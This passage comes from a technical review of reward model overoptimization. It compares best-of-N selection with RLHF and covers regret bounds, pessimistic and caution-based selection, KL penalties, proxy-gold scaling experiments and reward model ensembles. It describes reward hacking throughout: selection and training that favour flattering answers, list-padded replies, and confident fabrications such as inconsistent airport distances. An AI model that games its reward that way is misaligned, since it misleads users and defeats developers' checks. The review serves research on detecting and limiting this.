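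Two reward models with the same mean squared error (ε²) on ordinary answers can cause different losses when they select the best of N answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε² of 0.0001 could mean that the model overrates one answer in 100 by 0.1, or one in 10,000 by a full point. Suppose that the overrated answers always get the highest scores. At N = 100, the user receives an overrated answer 63% of the time with the common small error, for an average loss of 0.063 points, and 1% of the time with the rare large error, for an average loss of 0.01. At N = 10,000, the average loss is 0.1 with the small error and 0.63 with the large one.

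N therefore controls both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. Huang and colleagues found cases in which, even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε<sup>2/3</sup>, whereas the best possible method achieves a regret proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, these regrets are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-N matches the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if no single answer's probability has to increase too much to match the target. This condition is easier to meet when answers are either right or wrong, because the target can then spread its probability over all the correct answers. The developer must still find the right N, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

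### Limiting how much a high score counts

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of search from the degree of trust. Its target distribution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight that rises in a straight line with the score *r*:

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0, \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and find the cut-off λ at which the weights average one over the pool.
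2. Go through the candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer with the maximum possible score is certain of acceptance, and an answer below the cut-off has no chance.
3. Deliver the first accepted answer, or one further random draw if the algorithm accepts none.

This distribution maximizes reward minus a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio. In the three-answer example with β at 1, raising the flattering answer's score from 2 to 5 increases its chance of being delivered from 13% to 27% with the χ² version and from 19% to 83% with the KL tilt. A β of 1 isn't equally strict in both methods, but the χ² version's straight-line weight responds much less to an inflated score than the KL tilt's exponential weight.

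No answer's weight can exceed about *R*/β, so drawing more candidates can't keep amplifying the same error. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, regret stays below a fixed limit however large N becomes. Quality may still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The ideal β depends on *C* and ε, which developers normally don't know, so this method needs tuning too.

Soft best-of-N has a weaker form of the same protection. If scores span a range of *R* points, soft best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N or *e*<sup>R/β</sup>, whichever is smaller. By the same argument as for the second term of the regret limit, scoring errors therefore add at most √(*e*<sup>R/β</sup>ε²) to the regret, even with unlimited candidates. This limit is useful only when β is large relative to the range of scores. When *R*/β is 2, the multiplier is at most 7.4, but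 when *R*/β is 20, *e*<sup>R/β</sup> is about 485 million, so in practice only N limits the multiplier.

The team tested the pessimistic algorithm on school mathematics, competition mathematics and science questions, generating 20,000 responses per prompt. With Phi-3-Mini as the starting model and a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 candidates reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, at 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic algorithm, because it used the best β while best-of-N used a very large fixed N.

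### Why another analysis reaches a kinder verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the less favourable analysis by Huang and colleagues, which Block co-wrote, because the two papers measure success differently. Huang and colleagues use average true quality, whereas Sriraman and Block use true win rate, the chance that people (or whatever serves as the standard of truth) would prefer the delivered answer to one from the starting model.

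Average quality can depend heavily on rare, exceptionally valuable answers. If one answer in 1,000 is worth a hundred times as much as the others, misjudging it greatly lowers the average. Win rate counts a win by that answer the same as a win by an answer only slightly better than its rival. The worst cases behind the earlier result depend on such rare answers, and Sriraman and Block note that these barely affect win rate.

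They also replace squared error with pairwise error, the share of comparisons between two ordinary answers in which the reward model and the true standard disagree. Pairwise error matches how developers train reward models and, like best-of-N's choices, doesn't change if every score is multiplied by ten. But this replacement alone would not make best-of-N close to optimal, because a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee anything about average true quality. When answers are only right or wrong, win rate and average quality are equivalent, and both analyses find tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

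Their upper bound on regret for best-of-N contains a term of roughly N times the pairwise error, so sampling too many candidates can still make answers worse. In the three-answer example, the reward model misranks only 9.5% of random pairs. The true win rate rises from 50% without selection to 61.5% at N = 4, then drops to 38% at N = 16, so people would usually prefer an unselected answer.

Sriraman and Block remove this decline by drawing N candidates, keeping the top 1/M by score, and delivering one of those at random. M sets how selective the system is, and a larger N only makes the top group more representative. With M at 4 and a very large N, the top quarter of answers in the example has one flattering answer for every four helpful ones, so average quality is 0.80. With M at 20, the top group contains only flattering answers, so someone still has to choose M carefully. Sriraman and Block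 expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method where quality doesn't have to hold up as N grows.

The choice between the two verdicts therefore depends on the application. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a writing assistant if users mainly care which draft they like better. For medical questions, average quality on a scale that reflects harm is more appropriate, because win rate counts a dangerous answer as one loss, the same as a clumsily worded one.

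### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The remedies so far use only the scores to decide how far to trust them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add a measure of how unusual each answer looks. They reason that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it saw in training, and that a larger N brings in more of them. Their method, caution, reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards a system for exploring situations it can't yet predict. It works in five steps:

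1. Freeze the reward model and choose one of its internal layers. For any answer, this layer produces a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Have the language model answer a set of training prompts, and train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the layer's numbers for those answers. This step needs no human labels.
3. When a user sends a request, draw N candidates and score them with the reward model as usual.
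4. Run the predictor on each candidate and measure the squared distance between its output and the layer's actual numbers. The distance should be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unusual ones.
5. Put both measures on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the distance from the score, and deliver the candidate with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model, which was also the weak scorer in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts, then tried up to 512 candidates on three benchmarks. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics than GSM8K, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at the best N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

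| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline in accuracy on GSM8K but didn't eliminate it. The paper describes accuracy as improving steadily with N, but its results show a fall from 82.6% to 81.1%. It also reports a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this is a relative figure comparing caution's result at its best N with the reward model's worst result. At N = 512 for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, which is still substantial.

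On the two harder benchmarks, the reward model's scores were so misleading that using caution alone, which selects the most familiar-looking answer, worked better than combining caution with the scores. In a GSM8K example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The wrong solution also lacked the required answer format, while a short correct solution that used the format rose from 976th to first. Some of the benefit may therefore come from favouring the usual format, which would help less with open-ended requests.

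The results also depended on the predictor's training target and size. The best final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the team trained the predictor to reproduce the output of the reward model's internal layer, and 74.9% when they trained it to reproduce the output of a random network. Larger predictors matched the layer more closely but selected worse answers, because they also reproduced its output for unusual text and so no longer flagged that text.

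Caution targets rare exploits. The flattering answer in the three-answer example makes up 5% of the starting model's output, so a predictor trained on that output would probably treat it as familiar and hardly penalize it. But a new and better solution might lose points for being unfamiliar.

### A test in robot control

The same failure can occur when a system selects actions rather than text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Their simulated robot sampled up to 75 short movement plans and used a physics simulator to predict each plan's outcome and score it for safety and progress. It carried out the best plan for five control steps, then chose again, up to 40 times in an episode. The team deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator, either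 by adding noise to predicted object positions or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

Across all 60 test cases and the three kinds of error, selection still helped on average. Going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%, so the scoring errors prevented most of the possible reduction in violations.

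Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda can with noisy position estimates, safe completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and each data point for a single task rests on ten episodes. A comparison that used the same saved situations for every N gives better evidence. Even when the system chose only among plans that the simulator predicted to be safe, it made 95 unsafe choices at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. A safety filter that relies on the same faulty predictions can't remove these plans.

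Soft selection helped a little. At N = 75, the settings that the researchers highlight raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when positions were noisy. Each figure comes from 600 episodes and has a standard error of about two percentage points. The best degree of softness differed among the three errors. Two of the results exceed the 49.8% that ordinary selection achieved with an accurate simulator. This may be chance, or it may be because even accurate scores covered only the next five steps.

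The team also refitted the relative weights of safety and progress. Safe completion barely changed with the overly strong arm and fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the weak one. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee in training

In RLHF, the KL penalty serves a similar purpose to a limit on N. It ensures that the ideal trained model's KL divergence from the starting model can't exceed the gain in reward divided by β. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, no behaviour's frequency can then change by more than √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, flattery can become at most ten percentage points more common, whatever the reward model's errors. At 2 nats, the limit reaches 100 points and no longer restricts anything.

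The penalty can't guarantee that the change improves the answers, because it depends only on the probabilities of answers under the two models. It penalizes a shift towards flattery as much as an equally large shift towards accuracy. Huang and colleagues add that in some cases no choice of β lets the tilted distribution reach the best possible regret. They report from earlier work that training with a χ² penalty can reach it.

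The guarantee is weakest when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that RLHF can lead to reward hacking under such errors despite the KL penalty.

For example, suppose that for any *t* above 1, the chance that the reward model overrates one of the starting model's answers by more than *t* points is 1/*t*³. Now consider a trained model that gives answers overrated by more than 10,000 points in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score is at least about 100 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.22 nats. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million points in 0.1% of cases, the gain is at least about 1,000 points and the divergence is 0.034 nats. Repeating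 this step, with answers overrated by 100 times as much and given a tenth as often, increases the gain without limit while the divergence approaches zero, so no fixed β is large enough for the KL penalty to outweigh the gain. In the terms of the previous section, *Z* is infinite and the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

Such a model has an enormous proxy reward, but almost all of its answers are the same as before, so their average true quality hardly changes. With the χ² penalty, the first of these changes would have a divergence of about 50 million, so the penalty would far outweigh a gain of 100 points unless β were tiny.

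The tails of the error distribution also determine how strongly a very high score indicates a good answer. Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common, that a good answer deserves one point more than a bad one, and that the scoring error is independent of quality. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a score five points above what a bad answer deserves is 90 times as likely to come from a good answer as from a bad one. With the heavy-tailed errors above, even a score 100 points above that level is only 1.04 times as likely to come from a good answer. Stronger optimization therefore keeps improving answers when errors are normal, but when they are heavy-tailed it eventually selects almost entirely for error, both in best-of-N and in training.

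This argument assumes ideal optimization. A training run that sampled a million answers would almost certainly never produce one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, as in the first heavy-tailed change. Developers can also cap the scores or convert them to quantiles so that no single error earns an unlimited reward, though a capped reward model can still rank a bad answer first. Reward models differ in how often they make large errors near the top of their range, and their calibration there matters both for selecting answers at inference and for training.

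### The controls a developer has

When a reward model selects answers at inference, a developer can lower N, follow the scores less strictly, or add a caution penalty for a single request. A service could use 16 candidates for mathematics, where it trusts the scorer, and 2 for emotional conversations, where it doesn't. Because proxy rewards keep rising past the hacking threshold, the developer needs an independent check, such as human ratings or checkable answers, for each kind of request that gets its own setting.

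In training, the developer chooses β before the run and can score saved versions of the model with a gold reward as the run proceeds. If quality has started to fall, the developer can stop and release an earlier version. Trying a different β requires another run, and the resulting model applies the same optimization to every request. Combining several reward models can reduce the influence of any one model's errors, both in training and at inference.

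The answers collected to calibrate selection can also help the developer choose β before training. To estimate the average true quality of the tilted distribution, the developer multiplies each answer's gold reward by a weight of *e*<sup>r/β</sup>, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. This can be repeated for many values of β with very little extra computation. The estimate is reliable only for behaviours that appear in the sample, and a set of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no example of an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A long training run could still make that exploit common.

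## Experiments with a synthetic judge

Theory alone isn't enough to predict how soon a real reward model starts to mislead, or by how much. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, because people would have to rate thousands of answers at every level of optimization pressure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a second reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. They optimized against the same kind of proxy reward model by selection and by RLHF, then scored both sets of answers with the gold standard.

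### The proxy-gold design

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter scorer from the InstructGPT project. The experiment had five steps:

1. A starting model, already trained on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold reward model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% for checking.
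3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Two even smaller proxies did barely better than chance, so they dropped them.
4. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once by best-of-N and once by PPO.
5. They scored the resulting answers with the gold reward model.

The experiment works even if the gold model isn't a good judge, because the gold model supplies the labels, as people do in ordinary RLHF. Any gap between the proxy's scores and the gold model's therefore comes from what the proxy failed to learn. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and expressed gold reward in standard deviations.

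One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how a weak proxy can pick a bad answer. A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100, it picked one that described a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, however, and the trends below appear only in averages over many prompts.

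### The fitted curves

In both methods the average gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each gold curve, writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{selection}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two formulas and from proxy to proxy. α describes how much gold reward optimization yields per unit of *d* before accounting for errors, and β describes how quickly that yield shrinks. The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from theory. The RL formula can't be accurate very close to the starting model, because its slope becomes infinite there.

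The selection curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward would peak at 1.25 standard deviations, at a distance of 6.25 nats from the starting model, which takes about 1,400 candidates to reach. It would fall back to the starting model's level only at 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates. The cost of sampling would stop a developer long before that. A training run has no such limit, because it moves further from the starting model as it continues.

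Gao and colleagues settled on the selection formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, which the standard formula puts at 5.9 nats. The curve still fitted when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000, or 10.0 nats. They ran no equivalent test of the RL formula, though a curve fitted to the early part of a run did extrapolate to the later part.

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, in both methods. α also changed with proxy size under selection but stayed almost constant under RL, so a larger proxy helped RL mainly by slowing the loss of gold reward. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

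The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. These results cover only two model sizes, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Selection and RL side by side

With selection, the gold reward rose and then began to fall at much lower KL divergences than with RL. This is partly because selection's divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers sampled, while the divergence of an unpenalized PPO run grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

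The curves for RL and selection look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, which both methods directly increase. RL at first needed a higher proxy reward than selection to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. A developer who could stop training at that peak would therefore have got better answers from RL, at least with these models and mostly default PPO settings.

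KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods because it counts every change in the model's probabilities, including changes that don't affect quality. Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to make it always open with "Certainly". That change adds 0.69 nats, more than best-of-4 selection does, and improves nothing. Selection using a scorer indifferent to the opening word would keep the even split. Gao and colleagues add the opposite case, in which a very small but well-aimed change alters behaviour a great deal. Divergence still worked well as a measure within one method, giving clean curves and consistent peaks, but a limit of, say, 5 nats doesn't mean the same thing for selection as for RL.

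### Which kind of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients with a taxonomy that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. It divides Goodhart's law into four effects:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, so some of the optimization goes into selecting noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better.
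- **Extremal:** optimization reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where the old relation between score and quality breaks down. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data and worse beyond some length.
- **Causal:** a feature goes along with quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information.
- **Adversarial:** the system being optimized actively manipulates the proxy.

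Gao and colleagues connect the regressional effect with α because normally distributed noise slows the rise in gold reward without reversing it. They expect extremal failures to account for most of β, and say that causal effects would look like regressional ones in their data. These are interpretations of the curves, since the experiment did not vary the four effects separately. The researchers thought their models were too weak for adversarial manipulation and warned that the formulas may break down for systems capable of it.

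### Ensembles of reward models

Some of a proxy's errors come from chance features of its training, such as the order of the data. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons may therefore overrate different answers, and combining their scores should reduce the effect of these errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this under both selection and PPO. They rebuilt the proxy-gold design with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia as the language model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In half the experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in random seed.

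The experiments combined the five proxy scores in three ways. Suppose four proxies give one answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The mean ranks the first answer higher, by 2 to 1.5. The minimum ranks the second higher, by 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also ranks the second higher, by 1.5 to 0.

In selection from up to 12,500 candidates with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensembles ended with more gold reward than the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Gold reward did not decline with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. A reader comparing answers would see a smaller gain than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices above those of a single proxy on about 58% of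 prompts. For the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figure exceeded 70%.

The same ensembles worked less well in PPO training. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. Overoptimization may have been less likely in selection because it stopped at a KL divergence of 8.4 nats and drew every candidate from the starting model. Even with a single proxy, the researchers had difficulty observing overoptimization from selection within their budget unless they added label noise.

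Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained their reward models on real human comparisons rather than labels from a gold model. They pretrained five copies of each reward model from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. To judge the results automatically, they used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen them.

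These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they often disagreed about which of many candidates was best. Given 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models with separate pretraining picked the same one only 40% of the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed 57% of the time, which suggests that they also shared more errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. With 64 summaries to choose from, a single reward model's selections beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining.

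The table uses the study's results to compare selection with RLHF, giving the larger reward model's average score for the delivered answers. Selection chooses from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue, and RLHF uses the best of the penalty strengths tested. The ensembles average the scores of five separately pretrained reward models.

| Task and scorer size | Selection, one scorer | Selection, ensemble | RLHF, one scorer | RLHF, ensemble |
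|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.73 | 2.37 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.93 | 2.32 | 2.65 |

With the weakest reward model on summaries, selecting answers at inference did better than any RLHF run. In the other three cases RLHF scored far higher, and ensembles helped both methods. RLHF's lead may be inflated, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, and further RLHF training lowered the win rate in more cases when PaLM 2 was the judge.

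Ensembles can't remove an error that all their members share. After RLHF for helpful dialogue, about half the answers from the ensemble-trained model contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Every member of the ensemble scored answers with lists higher, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one network and vary only the output layer, add small sets of trainable weights, or average the parameters of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such methods rely on a single pretraining run, and they found that ensembles built this way lacked diversity. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested four-member ensembles that differed only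 in seed. With the variance penalty, answers still grew towards the maximum permitted length, as they did under ordinary PPO, but they stayed shorter when the lowest of the four scores was used.

### What the KL penalty achieved

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at each divergence, as theory predicts, but didn't measurably change the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty only made the run settle earlier on the same gold curve, much as stopping the run would have done. They switched it off in all their other experiments because it also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their settings, and they could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

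Other teams found that the penalty made a large difference, which fits this account if the penalty mainly controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. Coste and colleagues trained for a fixed 3,000 steps. With one proxy and noisy labels, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent a decline in gold reward, and this considerably limited the final gold reward. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the final reward.

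Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained to near convergence at each penalty weight. In dialogue with a 220-million-parameter reward model, reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.43 to −0.35. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the same change raised the score from 1.59 to 2.32. A penalty can therefore be stricter than a good reward model needs and still be far too loose for a poor one.

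The most recent result favours weak penalties. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. At each step the language model writes new pairs of stories, a reward model picks the better story in each pair without giving a score, and direct preference optimization updates the language model's weights. A coefficient β restrains the model much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating under a 32-billion-parameter gold judge from 357 to 1,122 points on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. The measured divergence stayed below one nat, so these short runs may have ended before overoptimization set in.

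### Newer models, more data and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach was a constant plus a multiple of the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 improves the reward about a tenth less than going from 3,000 to 30,000.

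The evidence rules out growth in direct proportion to *M*, but it distinguishes less clearly between similar formulas. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation and the square-root version explained 99.2%. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied subjects.

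Their theory also bounds the gain that any method can get from *M* comparisons. The bounds imply that the useful number of candidates grows somewhere between √*M* and *M*, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify between 10 and 100 times as many candidates. Because the theory assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data, it predicts that gold reward levels off and never declines.

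Aouad and colleagues found the same growth when they replaced best-of-N with the tilted distribution, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers. They left policy training to future work, so this test covers only answers in the sample. Raychev and colleagues tested neither PPO nor best-of-N. The evidence that RL peaks higher than selection against the same proxy therefore still comes from models from 2022, with partial support from the table above.

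Developers can also counter overoptimization during training by pausing the run, collecting comparisons of the current model's answers, and training a new reward model on them before continuing. If each of *k* rounds covers an equal share of *d* and the coefficients stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of β*d* log *k*, so four rounds would add twice as much as two. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that overoptimization diminished, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the language model from its original weights in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less freedom to optimize.

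### What a synthetic judge cannot show

A proxy-gold experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect an error that both make. If people prefer a confident fabrication to an admission of ignorance, a gold model trained on their choices will score the fabrication higher, and a proxy that reproduces those scores perfectly will show no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it doesn't capture the gap between labels and what people want.

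In the riddle example, the answer with the highest proxy score at N = 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so selection had improved the answer by the experiment's own standard.

Coste and colleagues published sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. They judged the results of their two cautious ensemble methods to be strong. Yet the four answers from those methods placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at most one can be right. Such fabrications can go unnoticed when the average gold score rises smoothly.

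The gold model can also become unreliable as optimization proceeds, because it too must score answers unlike those it was trained on. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but this does not show that it can judge stories from a heavily optimized model. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a highly rated model opened with the same line.

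The researchers also used another learned judge to check one of the gold judge's rankings. The gold judge had rated models trained with quick-verdict judges above models trained with judges that reason first. On the usual Elo scale, its ratings implied that the quick-verdict models should win about 69% of comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 82% when they had 14 billion. Under the other judge, they won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. These samples are small, and the second judge also came from the Qwen3 family, so the results can't settle which judge is closer to human readers.

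## Direct comparisons judged by people or by checkable answers

A learned judge may share the errors of the reward model it is checking. People can compare the answers instead, or a program can check them, for example by running code. Few studies have compared selection with RL using either kind of test, and several of those gave the selection system many attempts at each question and the RL system only one.

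### One reward model used both ways

The most direct comparison comes from *WebGPT*. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser, with commands such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage, and then to write an answer from the quotations. The model learned this by imitating about 6,000 recordings of people doing the task. Most questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The reward model learned from about 16,000 comparisons, in which labelers checked whether each answer's references supported its claims.

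The team then improved the 175-billion-parameter imitation-trained model in two ways, using the same reward model for both. In one system, the model browsed and answered each question 64 separate times, and the reward model selected the answer it scored highest. In the other, PPO training changed the model's weights, and the model browsed and answered each question once.

People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's single answers 68% of the time, and the RL model's answers 58% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these are leads of 0.75 and 0.32 log-odds, so selection gained more than twice as much as RL. The same formula implies that best-of-64 would beat the RL model in about 61% of direct comparisons, but the published results compare each system only with the imitation-trained model.

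RL gained less than best-of-64 even though it moved further from the starting model. The team stopped the 175B RL run at a KL divergence of about 12 nats, whereas best-of-64 can be at most 3.2 nats away. Tuning the imitation-trained model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of its initial gap with the RL model. A study with a poorly tuned baseline could therefore credit RL with gains that simpler tuning would also have produced.

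The WebGPT team suggest four reasons for selection's lead:

- Having many attempts may help simply because it uses more computation at inference.
- The web is unpredictable. A system with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from imitation-trained models and from selection. It may therefore have been harder to exploit by selection than by RL, which produces less familiar answers.
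- RL requires careful tuning of its settings, and selection doesn't.

Adding RL to selection helped little. The team points out that both steps optimize against the same reward model, which RL in particular can easily overoptimize. RL also makes the model's attempts more alike, leaving less variety to select from. The team left RL out of its main systems for simplicity.

### Extra attempts or a better method

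The systems behind the 68% and 58% figures used different amounts of inference computation, because one made 64 attempts and the other made one. The same experiments include two comparisons with equal computation. When each model made one attempt, people preferred the RL model to the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. When both used the same amount of selection, RL no longer helped noticeably. Selection's advantage therefore depended on the additional attempts, and the team found RL useful when inference computation was limited.

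The additional attempts can still be a reasonable use of computation, because RL training also requires a lot of it. Each PPO iteration collected 65,536 browsing or writing actions, and the 175B run took 18 iterations, or about 1.2 million actions. If one attempt takes 30 actions (an assumed figure), best-of-64 adds 1,890 actions to every question, and after about 620 questions these add up to as many actions as the RL run. This count leaves out the computation used for weight updates and trial runs. But even if they multiplied the training computation by ten, RL would require less computation overall after about 6,200 questions, which a popular service might receive within minutes.

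The experiments can't show how much each of the four causes contributed to selection's lead. Hindsight about websites is one way the extra computation helps, because it requires several attempts. But a developer could remove the disadvantage RL has from the reward model's training data by collecting comparisons of the RL model's own answers.

In the OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to the posters' summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. The training data for the final reward models included more than 8,600 comparisons between two summaries written by PPO-trained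 models.

Stiennon and colleagues compared selection with PPO at equal average reward. They strengthened selection by raising N, the number of summaries drawn, and PPO by lowering the KL penalty. When the average rewards matched, labelers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. This agrees with the synthetic-judge experiments, in which the two methods' curves looked most alike when plotted against proxy reward. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers mention the result in an appendix without publishing the ratings. They also did not match inference computation, since selection drew N summaries and PPO wrote one.

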